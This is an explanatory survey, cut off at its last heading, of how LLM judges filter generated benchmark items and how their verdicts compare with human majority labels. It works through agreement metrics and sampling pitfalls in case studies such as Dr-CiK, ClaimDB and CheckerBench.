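# Checking LLM judges against human majority labels when benchmarks are generated at scale

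## How generated benchmarks use LLM judges and human labels

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually questions or tasks with reference answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Builders can write the items by hand or borrow them from exams and older benchmarks, but many now have a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots, write them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024 and found that 31.2% included at least some items written by an LLM.

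Some benchmark items written by language models have defects, which are faults that make them unfit for the benchmark. A question may contain its own answer, mention "the table above" when there is no table, or come with a wrong answer key. When there are tens of thousands of items, builders usually use another language model as a judge to find defects, then check the judge on a small sample that people have labelled. How far the benchmark can be trusted depends a good deal on that sample.

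### The pipeline

A typical pipeline starts from source material that the builders trust, such as a database or a set of documents. A model turns this material into items over several stages, whose outputs can each be checked separately. One stage might extract facts from a document, and a later one might combine a few of those facts into a question. After a stage, an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to rate, accept or reject a piece of text, assesses the output. The judge is a filter if its verdict decides whether the builders keep an item, drop it or generate it again. The finished items are usually audited before release, because some faults, such as two documents that contradict each other, only show up once all the parts are in place.

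In *ClaimDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) used roughly this method to build a benchmark of claims that a model must check against large databases. They took about 11,000 questions already paired with database queries and kept the roughly 6,500 whose queries combine a lot of data. They ran those queries to get the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote claims that the answers support, contradict or leave open. Three judge models from other companies checked every claim, and a rejection by any one of them was enough to discard it. The judges removed about 14% of the claims, and the released benchmark has 53,368.

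*TimeSage-MT* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about time series, runs 46 fixed rule-based checks on its generated tasks before any LLM reviews them. Human reviewers then apply a seven-item checklist, and the last phase repeats the rule-based checks and adds human spot checks. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate judge after each of several generation stages and regenerates what it rejects. Checking early can keep a wrong fact in the first stage from ending up in everything built on it.

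### Filtering items and scoring answers

Papers on benchmarks tend to use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for two different jobs. During construction, a judge filters items. After release, a judge may score the tested models' answers, often by comparing each one with a reference answer. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% use LLM scoring at least in part. What follows is mainly about filtering.

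A judge's errors have different consequences when it scores models than when it filters benchmark items. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a scoring judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60% with this judge: 45 points from correct answers and 15 from incorrect ones. That score is too high, but anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct it. Knowing a filter's error rates doesn't reveal which items are bad. A defective item that gets past the filter stays in the benchmark and affects the test of every later model. Rejecting a sound item does much less harm, because the generator can write another. Many builders therefore prefer a strict filter, although this argument assumes that the sound items they lose are much like the ones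 they keep.

Some projects use LLM judges both to filter questions and to score answers. For *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) needed a test set of questions about IBM technical manuals. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate each synthetic question-answer pair from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. A newer version of Llama then scored the answers of the models under test. Domain experts labelled a sample to check both judges. The filter had removed about 71% of the pairs that the experts considered ill-formed, and the scorer matched the experts' majority verdict on 84% of answers given from memory and 97% of answers given with retrieved passages. The 71% can't be compared directly with the other two figures, because it is a share of only the ill-formed pairs, while they are shares of all the answers checked.

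*Terminal-World* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that work in the command line, also uses LLM judges in both places. Three annotators scored random subsets of 200 samples for each job, and their average scores were close to the judges' averages. Similar averages are limited evidence of agreement, because two raters can give the same average while disagreeing completely about which items are bad.

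### What people label, and why only a sample

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to verify the quality of all their items, especially in large or machine-generated sets. Checking every item by hand is rarely possible. Theologitis and colleagues had about 64,000 claims and called manual annotation "infeasible". Three reviewers spending one minute each on every claim would have needed a total of 3,200 hours.

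They labelled 300 claims themselves. They used half to improve the judges' prompt. This half was a calibration set, meaning labelled items that builders use to adjust a judge or to choose between judges. They kept the other half as a held-out set for the final test. The split matters because a prompt rewritten until it fits 150 particular labels will look better on those 150 than on anything else.

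The held-out half contained only four defective claims. The judges caught all four, for a recall of 100%, but a panel that catches only half of all defects would also catch all four one time in sixteen. People found fault with under 3% of the claims in this sample, while the judges removed about 14% of the whole set, so if the sample is typical, most of the discarded claims were fine. Theologitis and colleagues accepted this openly. They cared more about catching bad claims than about agreeing with people, so their prompt told the judges to answer "no" when unsure.

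Reviewers also disagree with each other, so builders often collect several verdicts per item and use the human majority label, the verdict that more than half of the item's reviewers gave. Three reviewers choosing between two verdicts always produce a majority, but they may not when there are more options. In the study by Bhushan and colleagues, three experts could each mark an answer correct or incorrect, or mark the question ill-formed. When all three chose differently, a fourth expert decided. Settling a disputed item this way, or by discussion, is called adjudication.

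A majority label doesn't record how close the vote was. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, three trained readers labelled 1,000 model responses and were unanimous on 88.3% of them. Comparing a judge with the majority treats the labels for the other 11.7% as equally certain. Judges also tend to disagree with people more often where people disagree with each other. In the IBM study, the experts agreed with each other less on answers from memory (78%) than on answers with retrieved passages (95%), and the scoring judge also did worse on the answers from memory.

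So far, calibrating a judge has meant adjusting or selecting it so that its verdicts match human labels. In statistics and machine learning, the word more often concerns probabilities. A system is well calibrated in this sense if, for example, the things it rates as 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Cho and Lee (2026) use this second sense in *RARE* when they call LLM confidence scores "poorly calibrated" and rank candidates without them. A judge can meet the first standard and fail the second, for example by accepting and rejecting exactly the items that people would while claiming 99% confidence every time. Lee and colleagues use the word differently again, since their "calibration dataset" is a set of human-labelled answers used to measure a judge's error rates without changing the judge.

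### Comparing the judge with the majority

An item with both a judge verdict and a human majority label falls into one of four cells. Defects are the positive class throughout, so a "positive" is a defective item.

| | People: defective | People: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge rejects** | caught defect (*a*) | false reject (*b*) |
| **Judge accepts** | false accept (*c*) | sound item kept (*d*) |

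All the usual measures come from these four counts and their total, *N*:

- Recall is the share of defects that the judge catches, *a* / (*a* + *c*).
- Precision is the share of its rejections that are real defects, *a* / (*a* + *b*).
- Raw agreement is the share of all items on which judge and people give the same verdict, (*a* + *d*) / *N*.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement after subtracting what chance alone would give: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

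In the last formula, *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge rejected items at random at the same overall rate. *p*ₑ is the product of the judge's and the people's rejection rates plus the product of their acceptance rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Papers differ on which class is positive. Lee and colleagues treat correct answers as positive, so their specificity corresponds to recall for defects.

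Suppose people label 100 items and find 10 defective. One LLM judge passes all 100, while another flags 12, of which 7 are among those 10.

| | Passes everything | Flags 12 items |
|---|---|---|
| Caught defects | 0 | 7 |
| False accepts | 10 | 3 |
| False rejects | 0 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 92% |
| Recall | 0% | 70% |
| Precision | undefined | 58% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

For the second judge, chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.59. The two judges have nearly the same raw agreement, even though the first removes no items. The second reduces the share of defective items from 10% to about 3.4% (3 of the 88 it keeps), but also removes 5 sound items.

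In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), LLM validators agree with the human majority on about 94 to 95% of sentence pairs in a grammar benchmark. But a panel of these validators flags only 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% are bad.

A filter with mediocre agreement can catch most defects, too. Cho and Lee built a pipeline that generates questions about financial, legal and patent documents, and had eight researchers check two of its filters on 480 items. The filter on extracted facts caught 69 of 77 defects, a recall of 89.6%, but also rejected 51 items that had no defect. Its raw agreement was 75.4%, well below that of the do-nothing judge in the example. The recall figure depends on the makeup of the sample, half of which was items the filter had rejected. If the filter rejected only a fifth of items, the same error rates among accepted and rejected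 items would put recall at about 68%.

Researchers disagree about whether kappa is the right remedy, because it can be low even when two raters almost always agree if one verdict is rare. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, that are less sensitive to an uneven split between verdicts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kappa and raw agreement. The concern about kappa is reasonable when measuring whether human annotators are consistent. When the judge is used as a filter, though, the alternatives have the same problem as raw agreement: they barely separate a judge that passes everything from a useful one. With two verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives the judge that passes everything 0.80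 and the useful judge 0.84. AC1 gives them 0.89 and 0.90. If a benchmark's builder reports the four counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Where the practice came from and how papers report it

The practice of justifying an LLM judge by its agreement with people comes largely from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The team wanted to know which chatbot answers people prefer, but found human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, they collected around 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers from six models. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

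In this scoring task, the judge chose the better of two answers, so random guessing would agree half the time. Its choices were compared with those of individual voters, not with a majority label. Filtering for a rare defect is a different task, and 85% agreement on preferences doesn't show that a model can do it.

Many papers now use LLM judges without reporting any such comparison. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. In 2025, 46% of the papers used an LLM judge, up from under 1% before 2023, but only 16% explicitly validated one against human evaluation. Over the whole period, 254 of the 679 papers with a judge did so. Another 179 had both a judge and human ratings but never compared them, although about three quarters of these used both to measure at least one of the same criteria. The survey covers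 the scoring of generated text, so the validation rate for judges used as filters could be higher or lower.

Papers that do report a check mostly give raw agreement, kappa or a correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 across ten medical studies, and the study with the lowest kappa had a raw agreement of 0.80. A single overall number can also hide poor performance on particular criteria. Yang and colleagues broke results down by criterion and found that judges tracked human ratings of overall quality fairly well, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. They recommend labelling a subset for each criterion separately.

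## Case report: one calibrated judge for each stage of Dr-CiK

Tang and colleagues described how they checked their judges for Dr-CiK more fully than most benchmark builders do. They published the stages that people reviewed, the number of verdicts, the standard a judge had to meet, and the prompts, so readers can follow one calibration from start to finish and decide how far to rely on it. The first version of the benchmark, released in May 2026, had 240 tasks. The October revision has 279, of which 199 come from existing forecasting datasets and 80 from explanations that domain experts wrote for real data.

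### The task

Each Dr-CiK task gives an AI agent a series of past measurements and asks it to forecast the ones that follow. The numbers alone usually aren't enough. In one example from *Context is Key*, an older benchmark that supplied some of the tasks, withdrawals from a cash machine will fall to zero during a planned outage, whatever the past pattern was. *Context is Key* gives the forecaster the relevant text, but in Dr-CiK the agent has to find it in a large pool of documents. A typical task has about 12 supporting documents, which contain useful information, and 25 distractors, which look relevant but would lead to a wrong forecast or add nothing.

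In one task, the agent sees a house's hourly electricity use up to 19 October 2025 and must forecast the next 180 hours. According to the source text, the owner stayed elsewhere during a renovation that finished on 13 October, and the first 169 readings were low. After that the house was fully occupied, and its consumption rose permanently.

### Four stages and their judges

Google's Gemini 3 Flash turns a source text like this into a set of documents in eight steps. The early steps give the subject an invented identity, so the house becomes "Riverside Cottage 12". People reviewed four later stages, each of which has its own judge, a small OpenAI model with a prompt written for that stage.

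| Stage | What the generator produces | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence extraction | A list of events from the source text, with their causes and dates | GPT-5.4 nano |
| Reasoning chain | A longer chain of steps that connects the events | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Supporting documents | Memos, logs and reports that each carry part of the chain | GPT-5.4 nano |
| Distractor documents | Plausible documents that don't help with the forecast | GPT-5.4 mini |

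For the cottage, evidence extraction gives five items: a background description, the hours of the renovation, the 169 low readings, the return to full occupancy at 1:00 am, and the permanent increase. The Evidence Judge checks such a list against nine criteria, including whether it covers everything meaningful in the source text and whether the text supports every causal link. If the source mentions a limit on the series, such as a maximum capacity, the limit needs its own entry, and omitting it is a major fault. Dividing the text into events in a different but reasonable way is not a major fault.

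The reasoning-chain stage adds intermediate steps so that an agent has to combine several documents to reach the answer. Its judge checks that each step follows from the one before and that the early steps don't reveal the outcome. One unusually detailed instruction requires the judge to list every descriptive detail about a change, such as whether it was "rapid" or "gradual", and confirm that the chain still attaches the detail to the same change. A chain that merges two differently described changes into one vaguer statement should fail.

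The judge for supporting documents reviews all of a task's documents at once. Together they must contain every useful detail, and each should pass for a real memo or report. It is a major fault if one document gives the site a different name or the event a different date. For every fault, the judge must identify the documents to regenerate and write an instruction specific enough to fix the problem.

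Distractors come in five types, and the last judge checks one type at a time. In a task about US-style unemployment claims, the real driver is a rise in interest rates that began in 2022. One distractor describes an earlier rise, in 2015 and 2016. Another describes a different labour registry, where claims stay between 180,000 and 195,000. A third misreads the past data as a run of shrinking peaks. The other two types are a false cause and on-topic filler. The judge must check that each distractor is realistic, relates to the task and fits its type. It must also reject any distractor that in effect restates the real evidence, because the benchmark would penalise an agent for citing something correct.

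This last prompt has slots for the source text, the distractor type, the documents and some type-specific rules, but none for the measurements, which seems to be a gap. Tang and colleagues instruct the generator to write misreadings of the data that a reader can detect only by looking at the data. Unless the type-specific rules contain the measurements, the judge can tell whether such a distractor sounds right for its type but not whether it is wrong. These distractors also matter most for the results. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and the strongest system tested, cited 78% of them.

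A fifth judge checks the early step that identifies the subject of each series. This judge runs on Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that generates the material. People reviewed four other steps, but not this one.

### How people reviewed the outputs

The reviewers worked in a dashboard that collected human and LLM verdicts for each sampled task and stage. They could filter by stage and find cases where humans and LLM judges disagreed. Opening a case showed the source input and the generated output side by side, with instructions for that stage. Reviewers marked the output as acceptable or unacceptable and could add notes about what was wrong.

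The notes are probably as valuable as the verdicts for improving a judge. If a judge accepts a reasoning chain that people rejected, the label shows only that the prompt needs work, while a note that the chain lost a date or merged two events shows what to change. Some of the finished prompts seem to have gained criteria this way. The prompt for supporting documents lists six criteria but later refers to "all 4 validation criteria", so two were probably added later.

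Having both sets of verdicts in one dashboard is convenient, but a reviewer who sees the judge's verdict before voting may drift towards it. Their agreement would then partly measure the judge's influence on the reviewer.

Seven reviewers covered 12 calibration tasks at four stages. They left 117 records, 79 with verdicts on a whole stage and 38 with verdicts on single entries within a stage. According to the main text, the annotators were the paper's authors. They knew the pipeline well, which helps with such a technical task, but people who designed the stages may also share assumptions about what a good output looks like.

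The judges can answer "correct", "needs correction" or "uncertain", while reviewers had only two options. Comparing their answers requires deciding how to count "uncertain". If it counts as a rejection, a judge can look strict just because it often answers "uncertain".

### At least as strict as the majority

Tang and colleagues revised each prompt until the judge was at least as strict as the human majority on the calibration set. A judge could reject an output that people accepted (a false reject), but it was not supposed to accept one that they rejected (a false accept).

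This suits a filter when the generator can replace rejected items. The final judges met the standard in "nearly all comparable cases", so the error the rule was meant to prevent is still possible.

The prompts favour rejection less clearly than the rule does. All four give the goal as "NOT perfection, but usability", and three instruct the judge to use "uncertain" sparingly and prefer "correct" if the output is usable. By contrast, Theologitis and colleagues told their ClaimDB judges to answer "no" when unsure. Lenient wording can still produce a strict judge, because its effect on a model is unpredictable and the detailed criteria favour rejection. The evidence that the judges are strict therefore has to come from comparing them with people.

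Once the judges were ready, Tang and colleagues discarded the 12 calibration tasks and generated the benchmark again from scratch. This was a good precaution because they had shaped the judges' prompts around those tasks, so the judges might have handled them unusually well. Keeping the tasks would also have left a few items in the released benchmark with a different history from the rest. The drawback is that none of the stage-level human labels apply to items in the released benchmark.

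In the final run, an output that failed its judge went back to the generator, for up to five rounds. Most outputs passed on the first attempt, including 98.6% at one stage and 94.0% at another.

### What the calibration sample can support

Twelve tasks and four stages make 48 outputs to review, so the 79 stage-level verdicts average about 1.6 per output, which is very few for a majority vote. If every output had at least one reviewer, at most 15 could have had three or more, and at least 33 rested on one or two people. A single reviewer's "majority" is just that person's opinion, and two reviewers form a majority only when they agree. Even if the reviewers had concentrated on fewer outputs, at most 26 could have had three verdicts, leaving one verdict for the other 22. The 38 finer records add detail about particular entries but are not additional votes on whole stages.

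The number of outputs that people rejected matters even more. Only those outputs test the strictness rule, because a judge can't be too lenient on an output that people accepted. If people rejected two of the 12 outputs at some stage, a judge that catches only half of defects would still satisfy the rule one time in four. Confidence bounds for samples this small are very wide.

The judge's performance on these outputs was not an independent test either. According to the paper's text, the team refined the prompts until they met the rule on the calibration set. A figure caption calls this "a held-out calibration set", but the tasks were held out only from the released benchmark, not from the tuning, so the final prompts may just have picked up the particular faults in 12 tasks. A few dozen labelled outputs from the final run would have made a real held-out set, like the one for ClaimDB. Ideally,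 three reviewers would have labelled each output, and the set would have included some outputs that the judges had rejected.

The rule also tests only whether a judge is at least as strict as people, so a judge that rejects everything would qualify. That can't have happened here, because such a judge would have stopped the pipeline, and the first-attempt pass rates rule it out. But the judge may be too lenient. If it accepts 98.6% of first attempts, the generator may be excellent, or the judge may be missing most of the defects.

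The pass rates set an upper limit on each judge's recall. The judge with the 98.6% pass rate rejected 1.4% of first attempts, so it caught defects in at most 1.4% of them. Its recall is therefore at most 1.4% divided by the true share of defective outputs. If 1% of outputs were defective, it could have caught them all, but if 5% were, it caught at most 28%. The judge with the 94.0% pass rate could have caught every defect if 5% of outputs were defective, but at most 60% if 10% were.

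The calibration labels could help to choose between these possibilities, because they show how often people rejected outputs. One rejection among 12 outputs would be a rate of about 8%. If the final run had been that faulty at the stage with the higher pass rate, its judge would have caught no more than about 17% of the defects. A high pass rate therefore can't count in the judge's favour until someone has measured how many defects there were to catch. This calculation isn't evidence that the judge was bad, because the generator may well have improved between calibration and the final run, and 12 outputs are too few to estimate a defect rate reliably.

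Those pass rates also don't suggest an especially strict filter. Dr-CiK's two judges rejected 1.4% and 6.0% of first attempts, while the ClaimDB judges rejected about 14%. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks have different generators and different kinds of items.

### Checks on the finished benchmark

Besides using the stage judges, Tang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inspect the complete set of documents. People then oversaw repairs to whatever it flagged. The audit prompt tells Claude Code to cover all tasks and write a correction plan without changing any files. The problems it looks for include documents that reveal the exact future values, numbers on the wrong scale and impossible dates. The prompt also forbids using forecasting results to decide whether a document is valid, which is sensible because removing the documents that current models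 handle badly would adapt the benchmark to those models.

The auditor has two advantages over the stage judges. It comes from a different company than the generator and the other judges, so it is somewhat less likely to share their blind spots, and it can compare the documents with the measurements. But the released prompt restricts it to supporting documents and explicitly excludes distractors, although the description of the audit includes checking that agents can rule distractors out. Neither the stage judge, which may never have seen the data, nor the final auditor would then have caught the misread-data distractors.

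A later audit fills at least part of that gap. It covers all 6,975 distractors, five of each of the five types for each of the 279 tasks. There is also a cloze audit with 908 blanks. A cloze test removes words from a text for the reader to restore, so every blank has a known answer. It can show whether a specific detail, such as a date or a quantity, is recoverable, without relying on anyone's impression that a document is "usable". It is less suited to finding a detail that shouldn't be there, such as a second date that contradicts the first.

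These audits ease much of the worry about sample size. They cover far more material than the 12 tasks, and they measure the share of defects left in the finished benchmark, which matters more to its users than how well each judge performed during generation. They don't replace the missing held-out test of the judges, because they examine material after regeneration and repair. An audit's reliability also depends on how well the auditor finds defects. If the auditor is a model, it needs a comparison with human labels for the same reason that the stage judges did.

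The forecasting experiments provide another check that doesn't rely on a judge. Tang and colleagues gave a Gemini-based forecaster the original source text, the version with invented names, or the extracted evidence. The forecaster did about equally well with all three, and much better than with no text. If evidence extraction had regularly lost something important, the forecasts should have been worse. This is fairly good evidence that the early stages preserved important information, but only information that this forecaster could use.

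The same experiment is less reassuring about the supporting documents. The forecaster did worse with a task's full set of supporting documents, and no distractors, than with no text. Tang and colleagues conclude that forecasters can't assemble the evidence from raw documents on their own. That is plausible, since the cottage's 14 documents total about 25,000 characters. But faulty or contradictory documents would also produce a result like this, so the result doesn't show whether their judge worked.

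An error in the source text can pass through every stage. The cottage's renovation lasted six hours, from 18:00 on 12 October to midnight. The 169 low hourly readings cover a full week, from midnight on 6 October to midnight on 13 October, yet the source text presents the owner's absence during the renovation as the cause of them all. In their discussion of the task, Tang and colleagues explain that the house was vacant the whole week, but the source text doesn't mention this. The extracted evidence repeats the faulty explanation accurately, and the Evidence Judge checks the extraction against the source text, so it has no grounds to reject it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the expert-written source texts may carry over into the reference evidence, but this example comes from the other part of the benchmark, so the problem isn't confined to the experts' texts.

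### The judge that scores the agents

Dr-CiK also uses a judge after release. Gemini 3 Flash checks whether an agent's report contains each item of the reference evidence, and the benchmark's headline result depends on these checks. On the tasks from existing datasets, Codex recovered 38.5% of the evidence, while the other four agents each recovered less than 5%.

Tang and colleagues compared this judge with other models and found 88 to 92% agreement, but they report no comparison with people. Agreement between models shows that the scores don't depend much on the choice of judge, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges found a match. If two judges each answered "no match" at random 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90% of items. With an agent like Codex, where matches are more common, chance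 agreement would be much lower, so the same figure would be stronger evidence of real agreement.

The cottage shows why human labels would help. Codex reported that construction ended on 13 October and that the house then reached full occupancy. The judge did not count this as a match because the report left out the time, 1:00 am. It also rejected a description of low consumption during the renovation because it omitted the number 169. Codex received no credit for any of the four items beyond the background description.

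Tang and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a forecaster needs exact figures to place a change correctly. Some readers would disagree, at least about the hour, because the forecast begins six days later and the readings already show when consumption jumped. If people would have accepted such answers, 38.5% is too low. Codex's lead over the other agents is so large that a stricter or more lenient judge probably wouldn't reverse it, but we can be less sure how much of the evidence even the best agent finds. In their list of limitations, Tang and colleagues warn that both kinds of judge may have systematic biases that "small-scale human validation might not fully capture".

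## Audits of LLM filters in other benchmark pipelines

Tang and colleagues tuned the Dr-CiK judges on labels from 12 tasks and never tested the finished judges on fresh labels. Several other teams published audits of their judges in 2026, using samples of 30 to 600 items. Most of these audits include enough detail to calculate how many defects a judge caught and missed, and how many sound items it rejected.

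### Equal numbers of accepted and rejected items

Cho and Lee use OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano for both filters they audited. The first screens single facts that a model extracted from financial reports, US law or patents. A fact has to make sense without the surrounding document, carry useful information and be more than metadata such as a file name. "The merger was announced" fails because a reader can't tell which companies merged. The second filter screens questions that combine one to four of these facts. It discards any question that fails any of five criteria, one of which is that the question must not contain its own answer.

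For each filter, Cho and Lee took 120 items it had accepted and 120 it had rejected. Eight researchers judged 60 items each, with one reviewer per item, and the group settled about 17 items by discussion. Most labels are therefore one reviewer's opinion, and the audit can't show how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. The question filter caught 61 of 73 defects (83.6% recall) but also rejected 59 sound questions (50.8% precision). The fact filter did slightly better, with 89.6% recall and 57.5% precision.

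Oversampling rejected items gives auditors many defects to examine. A random sample may contain very few, as in ClaimDB's held-out set, which had four.

Such a sample can also inflate recall. For the fact filter, the reviewers found 8 defects among the 120 accepted facts and 69 among the 120 rejected ones, which gives a recall of 90% for defects. If the filter accepted 90% of all facts in practice, it would accept 1,080 for every 120 it rejected. At the same defect rate, 72 of those 1,080 would be bad, and recall would be only 49%.

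| | Audit sample, 50% accepted | Pipeline, 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted facts | 120 | 1,080 |
| Defects among them | 8 (6.7%) | 72 (6.7%) |
| Rejected facts | 120 | 120 |
| Defects among them | 69 (57.5%) | 69 (57.5%) |
| Recall | 69 of 77 (89.6%) | 69 of 141 (48.9%) |
| Raw agreement | 75.4% | 89.8% |

Recall drops to about 49%, although the filter is no worse at judging either group. Raw agreement rises because most of the items are now sound facts that the filter accepts.

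The defect rate among accepted facts stays at 6.7% however many facts the filter rejected, because the 120 accepted facts in the audit represent only the accepted group. Precision is also unaffected, since it depends only on the rejected facts. Recall depends on both groups, so calculating it requires their true sizes rather than the equal sizes the auditors chose.

The 90% acceptance rate is hypothetical. In the three audited domains, the fact filter accepted between 55.6% and 58.0% of facts. Because these rates are close to half, its recall is about 87%. A filter that accepted 90% would probably have different error rates within each group.

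The 6.7% is the more useful number for someone using the benchmark, because it measures how many of the facts that passed the filter were bad. It is a rough estimate, since with 120 facts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%. If 6.7% of facts are bad and the faults are independent, about 24% of questions that combine four facts contain at least one bad fact. A ranking step and the question filter should remove some of these questions, but reviewers still found 12 defects among 120 questions that the question filter had accepted.

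Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, used the same kind of sample on a much smaller scale. Part of their project turned BIRD, an older set of questions paired with database queries, into a test of reasoning over several tables. The reference answer comes from running the query, so it is wrong if the query doesn't match the question. They asked GPT-5 to compare each question with its query and to answer "Yes" only when confident that they matched. It accepted 1,024 of 2,258 pairs.

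They then checked 15 accepted and 15 rejected pairs by hand. People agreed with the judge on 70% of the pairs, but would have kept 7 of the rejected ones and thrown out 2 of the accepted ones. The judge therefore rejected 8 of the 10 pairs that people would have thrown out, a recall of 80%. Correcting for the real acceptance rate raises recall only slightly, to about 83%.

Thirty labels are too few to establish that the result is a "high-precision subset" of valid pairs, as Singh and colleagues describe it. Two bad pairs out of 15 is 13%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Among 1,024 test items, that could mean about 20 to 400 wrong answer keys.

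### Random samples with several reviewers

Bhushan and colleagues sampled their question-answer pairs before filtering, so the recall they measured needs no such correction. Three domain experts reviewed each of 100 pairs, 50 from each of two IBM manuals. They judged 24 pairs ill-formed, and the filter removed 71% of these, or 17 pairs. In one typical removed pair, the question asks for a program's status, memory and CPU use, and the reference answer for two of the three is "Not specified". With only 24 ill-formed pairs, the true recall could be as low as 49% or as high as 87%.

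The number of sound pairs the filter removed isn't reported, but it can be estimated from the other figures. The filter cut the first manual's test set from 425 pairs to 313 and the second's from 2,269 to 1,554, removing 827 pairs in total. The experts found 18% of the sampled pairs ill-formed for the first manual and 30% for the second, which suggests about 757 ill-formed pairs across both sets. If the filter caught 71% of these, it removed about 536 ill-formed pairs and about 290 sound ones. About 220 ill-formed pairs would then remain among the 1,867 it kept, or 12%.

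*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough labelling. It tests whether coding agents can write static-analysis checkers, which are programs that search source code for a type of flaw without running the code. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, decides whether a checker's warnings are false alarms, and assesses how the agent worked and whether the checker targets the right flaw. These judgments are used for scoring rather than filtering. However, a task was included in the benchmark only if a trial agent's checker had passed similar tests, so judgments of this kind also affected what the benchmark contains.

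Three annotators labelled all 600 sampled items, and a majority vote settled the 57 on which they disagreed. They couldn't see which model had done the work or what the judge had decided, so the judge's verdicts couldn't influence their labels, as they might in a shared dashboard like Dr-CiK's. For 400 items, the judge had to accept or reject a submission. It correctly rejected 101 of the 119 submissions that people rejected, wrongly accepted the other 18, and wrongly rejected 14 that people accepted. The other 200 items were warnings, where the judge identified 44 of the 51 false alarms but dismissed 5 genuine warnings.

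The judge accepted 285 submissions and the annotators accepted 281, so those two kinds of error nearly cancel out. This balance suits a judge used for scoring, because every agent's score would be too low if it rejected sound work as freely as Cho and Lee's filters do.

### Figures that are easy to misread

In *DSEffi-Bench*, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) report two high kappas that probably don't measure their judge. They built a benchmark of data-science programming tasks in which speed matters, starting from 17,257 Stack Overflow posts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 first judged whether each post posed a real efficiency problem, which left 5,850 posts. It then judged whether the accepted answer contained a concrete, reproducible solution, which left 4,360.

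To calibrate these filters, two authors independently labelled 385 random posts per stage, a sample size meant to estimate a percentage to within five points. The paper reports a kappa of 0.93 for the first stage and 0.71 for the second, but does not specify which two raters these values compare.

The two kappas most likely measure agreement between the two authors. Cohen's kappa compares exactly two raters, and the preceding sentence in the paper introduces two. To compare the judge with people, Gong and colleagues would have had to merge the authors' labels or report a separate kappa for each author, and they mention neither. If this reading is right, the kappas don't depend on the judge's labels, and the recall and precision of the filters are unknown.

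The kappas are still a useful measure of how clear the criteria are. If each author rejected about a quarter of the posts at the second stage, as the judge did, a kappa of 0.71 means they disagreed on about 11% of the posts, or 42. Somebody would have to settle those disagreements before comparing the judge with a single human label.

Singh and colleagues seem to have mislabelled two recall figures as precision. Besides the BIRD filter, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare generated answers with reference answers, and kept only the reasoning behind accepted answers as training material. In an audit of 57 answers, the judge rejected 8 that people considered correct and accepted 1 that they considered wrong. The paper gives the judge's "precision" as 96.67% for wrong answers and 70.37% for correct ones. These percentages fit the error counts only if people considered 30 answers wrong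 and 27 correct, and the judge agreed on 29 and 19 of them respectively, which makes both figures recall. A precision of 70% for accepted answers would mean that about three in ten were wrong, but on these counts only 1 in 20 was.

Their third audit covers 30 pairs of reasoning traces (written explanations of how to reach an answer), each with one good trace and one deliberately flawed one. People and GPT-5-mini scored both traces from 0 to 5 for correctness, faithfulness to the tables and coherence. The model's averages were 0.1 to 0.6 points lower than the human ones on every measure. The paper reports only these averages, which are weak evidence of agreement, as they were for Terminal-World. The judge's scores were used to describe the finished training data, not to filter it.

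CheckerBench's headline kappa of 0.85 is slightly inflated. The judge did three kinds of task with each of two analysis tools, and the six separate kappas range from 0.76 to 0.86, with only one above the combined figure. This is because "positive" means a false alarm for warnings (about a quarter of them) but an acceptance for submissions (about 70% of them). Combining the two makes positives and negatives look almost evenly balanced, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and raises kappa. If defects are the positive class throughout, the same 600 verdicts give a kappa of 0.82.

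That is still good agreement. On average, two annotators disagreed on 6.3% of items, and the judge disagreed with the majority on 7.3%. But a majority label from three annotators varies less than one annotator's label, so a judge as reliable as the annotators should disagree with the majority on fewer than 6.3% of items.

Of the 240 items that the filters accepted in Cho and Lee's audit, 20 (8.3%) were false accepts. Cho and Lee report a rate of 4.2% because they divide by all 480 items, including the 240 that the filters rejected, which can't be false accepts.

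### Losing sound items to keep defects out

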